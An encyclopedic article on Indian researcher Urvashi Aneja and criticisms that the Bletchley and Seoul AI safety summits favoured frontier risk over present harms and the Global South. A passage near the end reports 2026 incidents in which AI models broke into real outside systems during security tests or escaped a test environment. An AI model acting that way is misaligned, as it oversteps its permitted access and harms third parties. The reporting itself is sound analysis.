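# Urvashi Aneja and the AI safety agenda of the Bletchley and Seoul summits

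## The two summits and what Aneja has said publicly

Urvashi Aneja is a researcher and policy analyst in India who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people outside rich countries. She founded and directs Digital Futures Lab, which researches the social effects of new technology. Her work overlaps with a criticism that researchers and civil society groups made of the first two international summits on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. These critics say the organisers concentrated on the most advanced AI models and the chance of a future catastrophe, and so sidelined the harm AI already does and the priorities of poorer countries. They also object that a few governments and companies controlled the agenda.

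### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced it as a meeting where governments, AI companies, civil society groups and researchers would discuss the risks of AI, especially at the frontier of development, and how to reduce them through international coordination.

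OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had appeared almost a year before the Bletchley summit. Perrigo (2023) wrote in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that its popularity revived a once niche school of thought, which held that AI could sooner or later pose an existential risk. Existential risk, or "x-risk", is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Senior politicians had only recently taken up the subject. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Bletchley as a marked shift from policymakers' earlier focus on "AI ethics".

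The hosts built the programme around frontier AI. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, defined this as general-purpose AI models that can do many kinds of task at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 these were mainly large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, which learn from enormous quantities of text. A model leaves this category once better ones overtake it, even if millions of people still use it. A program that only scores welfare applications, or only matches faces against a police database, was never in it, however many people it affects.

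Officials explained the summit's scope in the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit*. They thought a small set of potential harms was most likely to arise at the frontier or, in a few cases, through very specific "narrow" systems, which handle a limited range of tasks. They included those few narrow systems because they could not predict how general the riskiest future systems would be. This scope was the hosts' choice and was not required by their definition of AI safety, which was much wider. It covered preventing and mitigating harms from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world, including psychological and economic harm. By that definition, a hiring program that rejects qualified women is a safety problem, yet it would have had no obvious place at a summit on frontier models.

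The government published the introduction on 26 September. Weeks before the summit opened, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* that critics were already calling for it to cover more than frontier AI. Much of the dispute concerned the harm that AI systems already in use do to people, such as biased decisions, surveillance or worse working conditions.

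The line between present harms and existential risk is debatable. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that whether a threat is existential depends on how exposed and vulnerable a society is, as well as on the nature of the threat. On this view, unequal exposure between the Global North and South can produce existential risks even without a world-destroying superintelligence. Most participants in the summit debate used "existential risk" in the narrower sense, and the rest of this discussion does too.

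The hosts had an economic aim as well as a safety one. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, told industry guests at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. Perrigo saw the government as trying to balance showing that it took the risks seriously with telling technology companies that Britain was open for business.

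The main diplomatic result was the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement that 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed together with the European Union. The signatories acknowledged both short-term and longer-term risks, held the creators of powerful AI systems responsible for making them safe, and promised to cooperate. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), begins with AI's potential for human wellbeing and inclusive growth. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) instead emphasizes the meeting's purpose of identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

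Delegates did not try to agree on enforceable rules. The practical results were new bodies and a promise from industry:

- Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a permanent public body that tests advanced models. The United States announced an institute of its own in the same week.
- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, agreed to chair an international report on what frontier models can do and what risks they carry. In its statement to the UK Parliament the government called this the "State of the Science" report.
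- AI companies agreed to give governments early access to their models for safety tests.

The promise of access was vague. Sunak had already announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access, and Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed. Sunak also did not make clear whether governments would receive the models' weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) or could only query the models through an interface.

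### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired an online session of leaders, at which selected companies presented the safety measures they had taken. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day, while the South Korean government ran a separate AI Global Forum at the same site. According to CSIS, the organisers reused the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. They billed the event as a "mini summit", and both attendance and press coverage fell.

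The agenda broadened at Seoul, where Yoon presented innovation and inclusivity as additions to safety and the organisers took the word "safety" out of the title. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, by the British research institute IFOW, records how panellists reacted at the AI Fringe, a discussion event on the summits. Many welcomed the change because it made room for known harms alongside existential risk. Others objected that it diluted the focus on safety, the one thing that set the British summit apart from other diplomatic meetings on AI. Allen and Adamson thought this objection had some merit.

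The most specific promises made in Seoul still concerned advanced models. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. As The Star reported in *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), the companies promised to share how they assess the risks of their technology, including which risks they consider "intolerable", and not to deploy any system if they cannot keep its risks below those limits. In their own statement, ministers named dangers such as a model escaping human oversight by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself.

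Japan, South Korea and Canada also extended Bletchley's institutional work by announcing safety institutes, and ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link such institutes in a network. Bengio's group published its interim report in time for the meeting. The criticism that the focus was narrow therefore fits the original plan for Bletchley better than the Seoul programme. The hosts in Seoul had widened the list of themes, though the concrete commitments had changed less.

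### Aneja's career and the term "Global South"

"Global South" here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The term is loose, and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2025), a German political foundation, warns in a policy report on AI that such labels often oversimplify the countries they cover. Its report instead uses World Bank income groups and counts countries with a national income of up to $4,515 per person as low- or lower-middle-income. India falls within that limit, but it is one of the few countries in the group that have a large software industry and signed the Bletchley Declaration. Aneja often writes "majority world", a name that draws attention to where most people live.

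Aneja came to AI from politics and the humanities. She studied philosophy and literature at Utrecht University and earned a doctorate in politics and international affairs at Oxford. She then taught for eight years, as a lecturer at St Hilda's College, Oxford, and as an associate professor of international relations at O.P. Jindal Global University in India. The World Economic Forum's *Dr Urvashi Aneja*, a profile from earlier in her career, lists cooperation between countries of the global South as one of her themes. It also lists her as co-chair of the scientific committee of an encyclopaedia of humanitarian action at the University of Geneva.

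From 2017 to 2021 she ran Tandem Research, a collective she had founded to study technology, society and sustainability. She was also a fellow of Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, where she worked with the Asia programme. At Digital Futures Lab her subjects have included the governance of AI, the power of large technology platforms, labour rights and gender. According to an older Digital Futures Lab biography, her research aims to draw attention to the "value conflicts and power asymmetries" that stand in the way of a fairer distribution of technology's gains. Her interest in who gains from technology and who makes the decisions about it predates both summits.

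Aneja has also served on Indian government expert committees on AI and frontier technologies. A later profile by Digital Futures Lab also lists the state of Telangana's committee on responsible and ethical AI and a United Nations committee on the safety of digital public infrastructure, the shared identity, payment and data systems that other services run on. She is on the expert advisory committee of the Global Index on Responsible AI and the advisory board of Quad9, an internet security service. IIT Madras's profile *Urvashi Aneja* lists her as an associate research fellow at its Centre for Responsible AI.

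She also takes part in AI safety meetings. Digital Futures Lab's newsletter *Issue #32* (2026) reports that she attended the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in Singapore and joined Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, to launch a UN laboratory on AI governance. Her participation suggests that she does not reject AI safety as a field.

### Her statements and the limits of the record

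There is no known op-ed, newsletter article, panel contribution or press quotation from between October 2023 and June 2024 in which Aneja discusses Bletchley or Seoul, so any account of her view of the summits has to draw on what she said on other occasions. She may still have commented on a panel or in a newsletter, so this is weak evidence that she kept silent.

| Date | Statement | Kind | Relation to the two summits |
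|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Comment for Chatham House | Short expert article | Four years before Bletchley |
| Early 2024 (approximate) | Conversation with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, on Al Jazeera | Broadcast discussion | After Bletchley; a general discussion that reflects her research |
| Spring 2024 (approximate) | Interview with the technology news site TechCrunch | Press profile for a series on women in AI | Around the time of Seoul; about her and her work |
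| January 2026 | Essay in the magazine *India Today* | Opinion article | Written in the weeks before India's own AI summit |
| 20 February 2026 | Launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a research network, in Delhi | Opening remarks | Part of the Indian summit |
| May 2026 | Keynote at re:publica, a digital society festival in Berlin | Public lecture | Based on research into AI and gender in India |

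None of these takes Bletchley or Seoul as its subject. They can still support conclusions of different strength.

Aneja's concern with present harms is the best documented part of her public position. In a remark to the news site Context, which Digital Futures Lab reproduces in *Racist, sexist, casteist*, she pointed out that people left out of datasets are still subject to the systems built on them, and that these systems reproduce bias and discrimination. At the 2026 Delhi summit she warned about rapidly deploying AI in combination with large-scale biometrics, according to Dhanam's *AI impact summit flags risks to women, minorities; experts call for safeguards*. The Federal (2026) quoted her there under a heading on India's need to build guardrails. It is fair to conclude that she considers harm from systems already in use a serious matter for public policy, but not that she thinks existential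 risk is unreal or that she wanted governments to leave frontier models alone.

Aneja's clearest statement on agenda-setting in AI safety came more than two years after Bletchley. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records her argument, made at the network's launch in Delhi, that organisations from the Global South remain underrepresented. Applying that argument to 2023 is an inference, but a plausible one, because her research had already addressed unequal power before then.

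Statements by Aneja's organisation, Digital Futures Lab, are less direct evidence of her own views. For example, the Lab publicised a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance from a network it belongs to. The submission calls for independent evaluation of AI systems and for attention to concentrated power, but several institutions stand behind it, so its demands are not necessarily all Aneja's personal opinions.

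Others did criticise the summits directly. At Bletchley, Vidushi Marda, a delegate from Bangalore who worked for the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society delegates came from the United States and Britain. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, complained of "industry capture" but welcomed what she saw as a late widening of the scope to nearer-term risks. Between the two summits, Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) argued in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that international AI governance enshrines the assumptions of the better-resourced North. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, who helped to launch the network with Digital Futures Lab, told Transformer for *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not adequately included the expertise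 and realities of the Global South. Aneja's published concerns are close to all of these, and closest to those of Adams, her partner in the network, but they do not show which of the specific complaints about Bletchley and Seoul she would endorse.

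## Present harms and the focus on frontier models

Critics of Bletchley and Seoul say that meetings about frontier AI leave out the harm that more ordinary AI systems do in poorer countries. Aneja's public statements supply part of that argument. The rest is a reconstruction from the summits' documents and from other critics. In steps, it runs like this:

1. A summit's attention is limited. It lasts two days and ends in a few promises, so work on one subject takes time from others. (Reconstruction.)
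2. The organisers chose their main subject by how capable a model is. (Documented for Bletchley. At Seoul it fits the firmest promises but not the whole programme.)
3. Much of the harm AI does in the Global South comes from ordinary systems used where data are poor and institutions weak. (Largely Aneja's own argument, though she makes it about AI in general and does not rank ordinary systems against frontier ones.)
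4. That harm therefore falls outside the summits' main work. (Reconstruction.)

The conclusion is about scope and can be checked against the summit texts. Many critics go further and say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. This is true only if present harm would have received more attention without such talk. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. The House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an article on AI and the Global South. Aneja's evidence bears mainly on the narrower claim about scope.

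### Aneja's evidence

In 2019 the Indian government was promoting AI under the slogan "AI for All". Its think tank, NITI Aayog, had picked five sectors in which to apply AI, including healthcare, agriculture and education. In *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy*, Aneja (2019) objected that Indian data on matters such as jobs and health were fragmented, unrepresentative or outdated.

Her main example was Manipal Hospitals, which had recently begun using Watson, IBM's AI system, to help doctors diagnose and treat cancer. Physicians saw a strong risk of misdiagnosis because Watson was trained on data from American patients that did not apply to India. Aneja gave no count of wrong diagnoses, so the case shows how harm could arise but not how often it did. The danger had little to do with how powerful Watson was. A system that is not among the most capable of its time can still harm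 patients who differ from the people in its training data, and a summit that selects systems by capability will overlook it.

To show who was missing from Indian data, Aneja also noted that women made up less than 30% of the country's internet users and that only 14% of women in rural India owned a mobile phone. Both figures are more than seven years old and probably too low now, since phones and internet access have spread quickly. Her argument does not depend on them, because she expected hundreds of millions more Indians to come online and thought this would solve only part of the problem. Most people, she argued, found work, healthcare and social protection through informal channels that keep no records. For example, a woman who buys a phone is still missing from the health data if she sees an unregistered practitioner.

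In September 2023, shortly before Bletchley, New Straits Times' *Skewed data feeding India's AI systems highlights biases* also carried Aneja's remark to Context about people who are missing from datasets but still subject to the systems built on them. The article also reports that Indian police arrest Muslims, Indigenous people and Dalits, who stand at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, at higher rates than others, so these groups are overrepresented in criminal databases. Context reported that Delhi police used facial recognition to identify and arrest dozens of men after communal clashes in 2022, and had also used it after a more violent riot in 2020. Most of the people they charged in both cases were Muslim. The charges show that any mistakes the software made would have mostly harmed Muslims, but they do not alone prove that it was biased, since police choose where to use it.

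In the same interview with Context, Aneja asked how much agency women or lower-caste people have to "check or contradict" a system's output, especially that of generative AI, which its makers design to seem human. The problem she raised resembles what philosophers call epistemic injustice, in which people discount what someone knows because of who they are. For example, a patient may know that a computer's account of her symptoms is wrong but fail to persuade the clinic that relies on it. Aneja also thought that "bias is always going to be there" despite technical fixes, and that designers should plan for it. If she is right, testing models before release, the main remedy to come out of Bletchley, will miss part of the problem.

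Her concerns about labour also go back to 2019, when she wrote that cheaper automation was already drawing factories back to rich countries, which would make it harder for India to employ its many low-skilled workers in export manufacturing. She doubted that the people who lost their jobs would get the new ones, because middle-aged workers with few skills find it hard to retrain. Meanwhile AI was creating poorly paid work, such as labelling data and moderating content, which is a form of deskilling for anyone who comes to it from a better job. Indians were among the largest groups on micro-work platforms like Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

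In a later paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect AI to affect skilled mental work first. Their examples are IT services and telemarketing, which companies in rich countries have moved abroad and could now automate at home. For India, with its large software industry, this threatens better-paid jobs than the factory work Aneja had in mind, and the threat comes from general-purpose models.

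Labour was also a theme of Aneja's conversation with Maria Ressa, which Al Jazeera broadcast after Bletchley. The broadcaster's description of *The AI Series* lists working conditions, democracy and the environment among the areas where AI was already affecting communities in the Global South.

By 2026 Aneja was describing AI systems that had reached hospitals, schools, courts and government offices across the Global South. In her opening remarks at the Delhi launch, which Digital Watch transcribed, she said that many of these places have weak institutions, deep inequality and low literacy. She said civil society groups working close to them can see risks that are "invisible" to laboratory tests. At the same event, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters break. The phrase for this in some local languages translates literally as "thrown away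 water", and an AI system that takes the words at face value could miss an emergency.

That example could involve a frontier model as easily as an older one. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, point out that Africans are already adopting frontier systems, while developers of safety tests mostly design and validate them in Western settings. Dangers that arise only under African conditions may therefore go untested. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* distinguishes between risks from a model's capabilities and risks from its deployment, meaning how institutions use it and on whom. This distinction suits Aneja's evidence better than the one between frontier and ordinary systems. Officials who test only for dangerous capabilities can overlook the harm even when they examine the right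 models.

In her statements, Aneja explains how AI causes harm and gives cases, but she does not estimate how many people it has harmed in the Global South or what share of the harm came from older systems.

### What governments wrote and what they planned

Governments did mention present harms at the summits, so the claim that the summits ignored them is false if taken literally. In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories noted that AI was already in use in housing, employment, health and justice and posed significant risks there. They agreed that "bias mitigation, privacy and data protection needs to be addressed", along with human rights, fairness and accountability, and called all of these "critically important".

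The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration welcomed the efforts of existing international forums on bias and privacy, but set their own agenda for frontier AI. They aimed to build a shared scientific understanding of its risks and to develop national policies to deal with them, including safety tests and more openness from developers. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier safety. The Declaration contains no similar programme for harms such as biased decisions about welfare or policing.

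The discussions went further than the Declaration. The UK government reported in its Chair's Summary that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same "energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. They talked about discriminatory training data and about developing countries that have little access to the technology but will feel its effects. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. Britain also included social harms such as bias and misinformation among the risks its new AI Safety Institute would explore. Both steps weaken the charge of neglect. However, the programme was development aid for innovators and institutions and gave people no new protection against AI systems that had harmed them, and the companies' promises at Bletchley concerned tests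 of their next models.

Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit used broader language in their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), calling it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", including those from current models. They encouraged developers and users of AI to prevent and remedy adverse effects, and recognised that safety tests should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, a point close to Aneja's later one about laboratory tests. They also committed to AI education and digital literacy. Yet the statement does not contain the word "bias".

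The most detailed plan again concerned frontier models. Ministers intended to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Their examples of severe risk were models that help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. They allowed that assessments could consider the context in which people use a model, so a threshold need not depend on capability alone. But they set no comparable target for reducing discrimination or protecting workers.

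A defender of the summits could accept this reading and still think the division of labour sensible. The Declaration's signatories said that frontier capabilities were poorly understood and that many AI risks cross borders, while other bodies already dealt with rights and discrimination. At Bletchley, Britain and other countries welcomed the Council of Europe's work on a treaty covering AI, human rights and democracy. Governments can also do much about present harms at home. According to New Straits Times, India had no AI law in September 2023, only a NITI Aayog strategy under which AI systems must not discriminate and must undergo audits. The summits did not prevent India's parliament from passing an AI law, and in 2019 Aneja criticised the Indian government's own plans.

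This defence is strong for a national police database but weaker for Watson, an American product in an Indian hospital, because the buyer's government may have little influence over how a foreign company trains its system. Most countries of the Global South also belong to neither the Council of Europe nor the G7, whose AI work participants at Bletchley also discussed. The scope claim therefore holds in a limited form. Governments acknowledged present harms at both summits and funded some related work, but they built their new joint arrangements around frontier models.

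### The evidence on displacement

It is harder to establish whether this focus distracted from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the usual argument for such a distraction into premises. One is that talk of existential risk increases excitement about AI and investment in it, which then distracts from current harms. The paper questions the first link because ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk, and the second because more investment need not mean less effort on current harms.

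The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, the day the Seoul summit opened, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

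The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first study, the same headlines raised the capability rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points. This effect was weaker in the third study and no longer significant after a correction for testing multiple hypotheses.

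One result did suggest that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about such threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the effect disappeared in the larger third study. Across all groups in the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

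This is good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one kind of risk, but much weaker evidence about Bletchley. All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, and they read a few headlines, whereas officials spent months preparing a summit. A minister with two days and a small staff has to leave something off the programme, even if voters can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

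*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses that question more directly by looking at policy, funding and search data. It finds displacement unlikely but does not treat the evidence as conclusive. The evidence lacks a comparison with what governments would have done otherwise. Without Bletchley, Britain might have hosted a summit on algorithmic discrimination, or no AI summit at all.

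### The Global South's stake in frontier AI

Another reply accepts Aneja's account of weak institutions but draws a different conclusion. In their 2024 paper, Abungu and colleagues argue that weak institutions, recurrent armed conflict and dependence on cheap labour would make future "highly capable AI" more dangerous in the Global South than elsewhere. They define the term as systems that match or outperform people at economically valuable tasks. They describe six dangers: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, the erosion of local cultures and a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction.

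Their surveillance example shows how present and future harms connect. Governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe, among others, already face accusations of using AI to monitor journalists and activists. More autonomous systems could watch dissidents around the clock at little cost, and courts and data protection laws in these countries are often too weak to prevent this. The authors conclude that general concern about AI is not enough and that people who care about the Global South should try to influence how companies develop the most advanced systems.

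This seriously challenges anyone who treats frontier risk as a rich country's problem. It challenges Aneja less, because her statements do not commit her to that view and her worries about jobs and surveillance overlap with those of Abungu and colleagues. They also lend some support to the premise that attention is limited. They note that poverty and conflict already take up much of these countries' resources, which makes it hard to prepare for new technology.

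An earlier paper by a partly different team, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence whether AI causes a global catastrophe. These countries may host data centres where companies train advanced models, and they have shaped international rules before. Some also supply the workers who rate a model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. These workers belong to the same low-paid labour force that Aneja described in 2019, and the paper argued that their work gives their governments some leverage over frontier AI.

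According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the social and political damage that existing AI systems do could make other threats to humanity worse. The paper proposes mechanisms for this but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research. It therefore supports studying present harms and existential risks together, but does not show how much either contributes to the other.

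Events in 2026 made it harder to call frontier risk merely speculative. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describing four cases where its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The Bletchley signatories had named cybersecurity as a particular concern, and in these cases frontier models had harmed outsiders.

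Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, criticised early accounts of a similar case that summer, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They complained that these accounts dwelt on a runaway model and paid too little attention to the people who had designed the exercise, or to questions of rights and accountability. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic found problems with both the test setup and the models' behaviour. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and the company believes the break-ins would not have happened if the isolation had worked. It also found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

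## Who sets the agenda, and how Aneja would widen it

Anthropic wrote the main public account of the Claude break-ins because it had the records of what its models did. Companies that build frontier models usually hold most of the evidence about them, and the second half of the criticism of Bletchley and Seoul is based on that advantage. Critics say that these companies and the summit hosts decide what counts as a risk, while people elsewhere live with the results.

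Companies influence the agenda because they control access to their models and employ many of the people who understand them, so officials need their help to describe the dangers. The host government chooses the theme, draws up the guest list and usually writes the first draft of the final statement. Aneja has criticised both corporate power and the underrepresentation of the Global South, but applying either criticism to the Bletchley and Seoul summits is a reconstruction of her position.

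### Aneja on corporate power

In *Aligning AI with the Public Interest*, an essay for *India Today*, Aneja (2026) argued that large technology companies gain influence partly by talking about catastrophe. She wrote that they had amplified fears of existential risk while presenting themselves as the only ones able to manage it, and had cast themselves as national champions. Of her known statements, this comes closest to the criticism of the summits. It concerns who benefits from talk of existential risk and leaves open whether the risk is real.

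The Seoul summit partly supports her account. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the companies agreed to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. But the fear also comes from people outside the companies, such as Bengio, a university researcher who led the international scientific report and does not sell a frontier model.

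Aneja attributes the stall in regulation more to rivalry between countries than to existential risk. By the end of 2025, she wrote, it was hard to believe that meaningful rules were imminent, although AI had become no safer. In the United States, the Trump administration prioritized keeping American companies ahead of China, federal regulators stepped back, and state governments' efforts to regulate met resistance. In Europe, worries about capital flight and slow innovation weakened earlier commitments to regulate digital markets.

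She also said that privacy had become a lower priority in international AI forums in the rush to "democratise" AI, and that civil society groups that wanted slower development or more selective use of AI found it harder to be heard. She argued that the dominant companies have a commercial interest in making the present course look like the only one.

According to the summary printed above the essay, India's "techno-legal" approach "falls noticeably short too". Under it, the government tries to build legal requirements into the design of technology, for example through software that records people's consent before releasing their data. Aneja's earlier remark that bias persists despite technical fixes suggests one objection, though this is an inference. Even when software confirms that a patient agreed to share her records, someone still has to decide whether the clinic should use an AI system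 at all.

That question also lay behind Aneja's criticism of "AI for All". She objected that the government was ignoring social issues that would determine whether the technology worked for most Indians. The way officials describe a problem affects whom they ask for help. If they see a rural clinic's trouble as a lack of diagnostic software, they will consult software companies and may never discuss why the clinic has no doctor.

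India Today's *It's Time for a Radical Rethink* (2024), published between the two summits, makes a similar argument. It calls both the enthusiasm about AI and the doomsday scenarios misleading exaggerations that distract from current harms. It also argues that young democracies like India cannot "leapfrog" the slow work of building institutions, and that the fear of missing another industrial revolution weakens their will to regulate. Online copies carry no byline, so the essay cannot serve as evidence of Aneja's own views.

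### Who signed, and who shaped the work

The official lists of signatories are a rough test of the claim that a few countries and companies dominated. The table leaves out the European Union, which signed all three government texts.

| Text | Signatories | From the Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries | 8: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda |
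| Seoul Declaration by leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries | 7: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | 1: Zhipu AI, from China |

These counts depend on how the Global South is defined. The table excludes Chile, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from the Global South because they have high incomes, and Turkey because it lies partly in Europe. Including all four would raise the count to 12 for Bletchley and 11 for the ministers in Seoul. The count for the leaders' declaration would stay the same, because only Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States signed it.

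The Global South was well represented at Bletchley by population, though not by number of states. The eight countries in the table have more than 3.5 billion inhabitants, but only three of Africa's 54 countries signed.

The companies were more concentrated, with nine of the 16 headquartered in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had two each, and Canada, France and China one each. For most of the companies, the home government to consult about thresholds was therefore the US government.

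A government can sign a declaration without having influenced its subject. Britain had fixed the scope of the Bletchley summit before the delegates met. In Seoul, the ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration also signed the plan to link their AI safety institutes, so no Global South government helped found the resulting network. Kenya joined later. According to Digital Watch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the Delhi launch of Aneja's own network in February 2026 that Kenya was still the only Global South member of the institutes' network.

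Bengio's report is a partial exception. Thirty countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the European Union and the United Nations. These experts could comment on how the report described the risks, but the summit had already made advanced AI the report's subject.

The lists therefore support a moderate version of the criticism. Some large countries of the Global South attended both summits but had little part in choosing the theme or building the institutions that followed.

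### The civil society communique

People inside the Bletchley summit made much the same case on its first day. Twelve organisations and individual researchers signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), dated 1 November. They objected that the organisers had invited only a small part of civil society, and wanted more voices from outside the Global North. They warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further and produce rules unfit for purpose.

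The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new ones that would require independent tests throughout a system's development and use, give injured people a route to compensation, and let regulators impose penalties. They also asked that any new safety institutes study AI where people use it, as well as in laboratories, and stay independent of industry, writing that "companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework".

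The communique's signatories argued that a society without institutions for dealing with present harms would be unprepared for future ones. This is a better argument than the claim that existential risk is a distraction, because it gives people who worry about catastrophe a reason to want ordinary regulation. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is a British think tank that works on extreme risks.

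Almost all the signatories were American or British organisations, or researchers at American institutions, so the list has the same weakness that the communique criticises. REAL ML, Vidushi Marda's organisation, was an exception. Neither Aneja nor Digital Futures Lab signed, but this does not suggest that they disagreed, because the communique was a statement by people who had attended the summit.

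### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Aneja proposes to widen the agenda by building up research outside the few countries that dominate AI safety. On 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit, she opened the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Digital Futures Lab founded the network with the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps, which works on public projects in India.

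According to Digital Watch's transcript, Aneja raised underrepresentation in her opening remarks and also said that many countries were unlikely to get their own safety institute soon, so nobody would bring their concerns to international meetings. She added that existing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, did not capture all the social harm she saw. Later in the session, she said that investment in safety had not kept pace with the spread of AI.

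The network would pass evidence from civil society groups to the companies that design AI tools and to the governments and international bodies that write the rules. Its members would also pool their resources and lobby together. Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of how well AI models work in different languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya;
- a classification of the harm AI does to women, as the basis for a database of incidents;
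- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better methods of evaluation, developed with ITS Rio and applied first to AI's effects on jobs;
- a study of whether generative AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The work on procurement comes closest to giving governments power over companies. A health ministry can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool until the seller shows that it works on local patients, even if the country has no AI law and no influence over how the seller trained the model. Aneja called procurement an important lever for shaping markets. But public procurement would not have helped much with Watson, because Manipal Hospitals is a private company. A small country's orders may also matter little to a large supplier.

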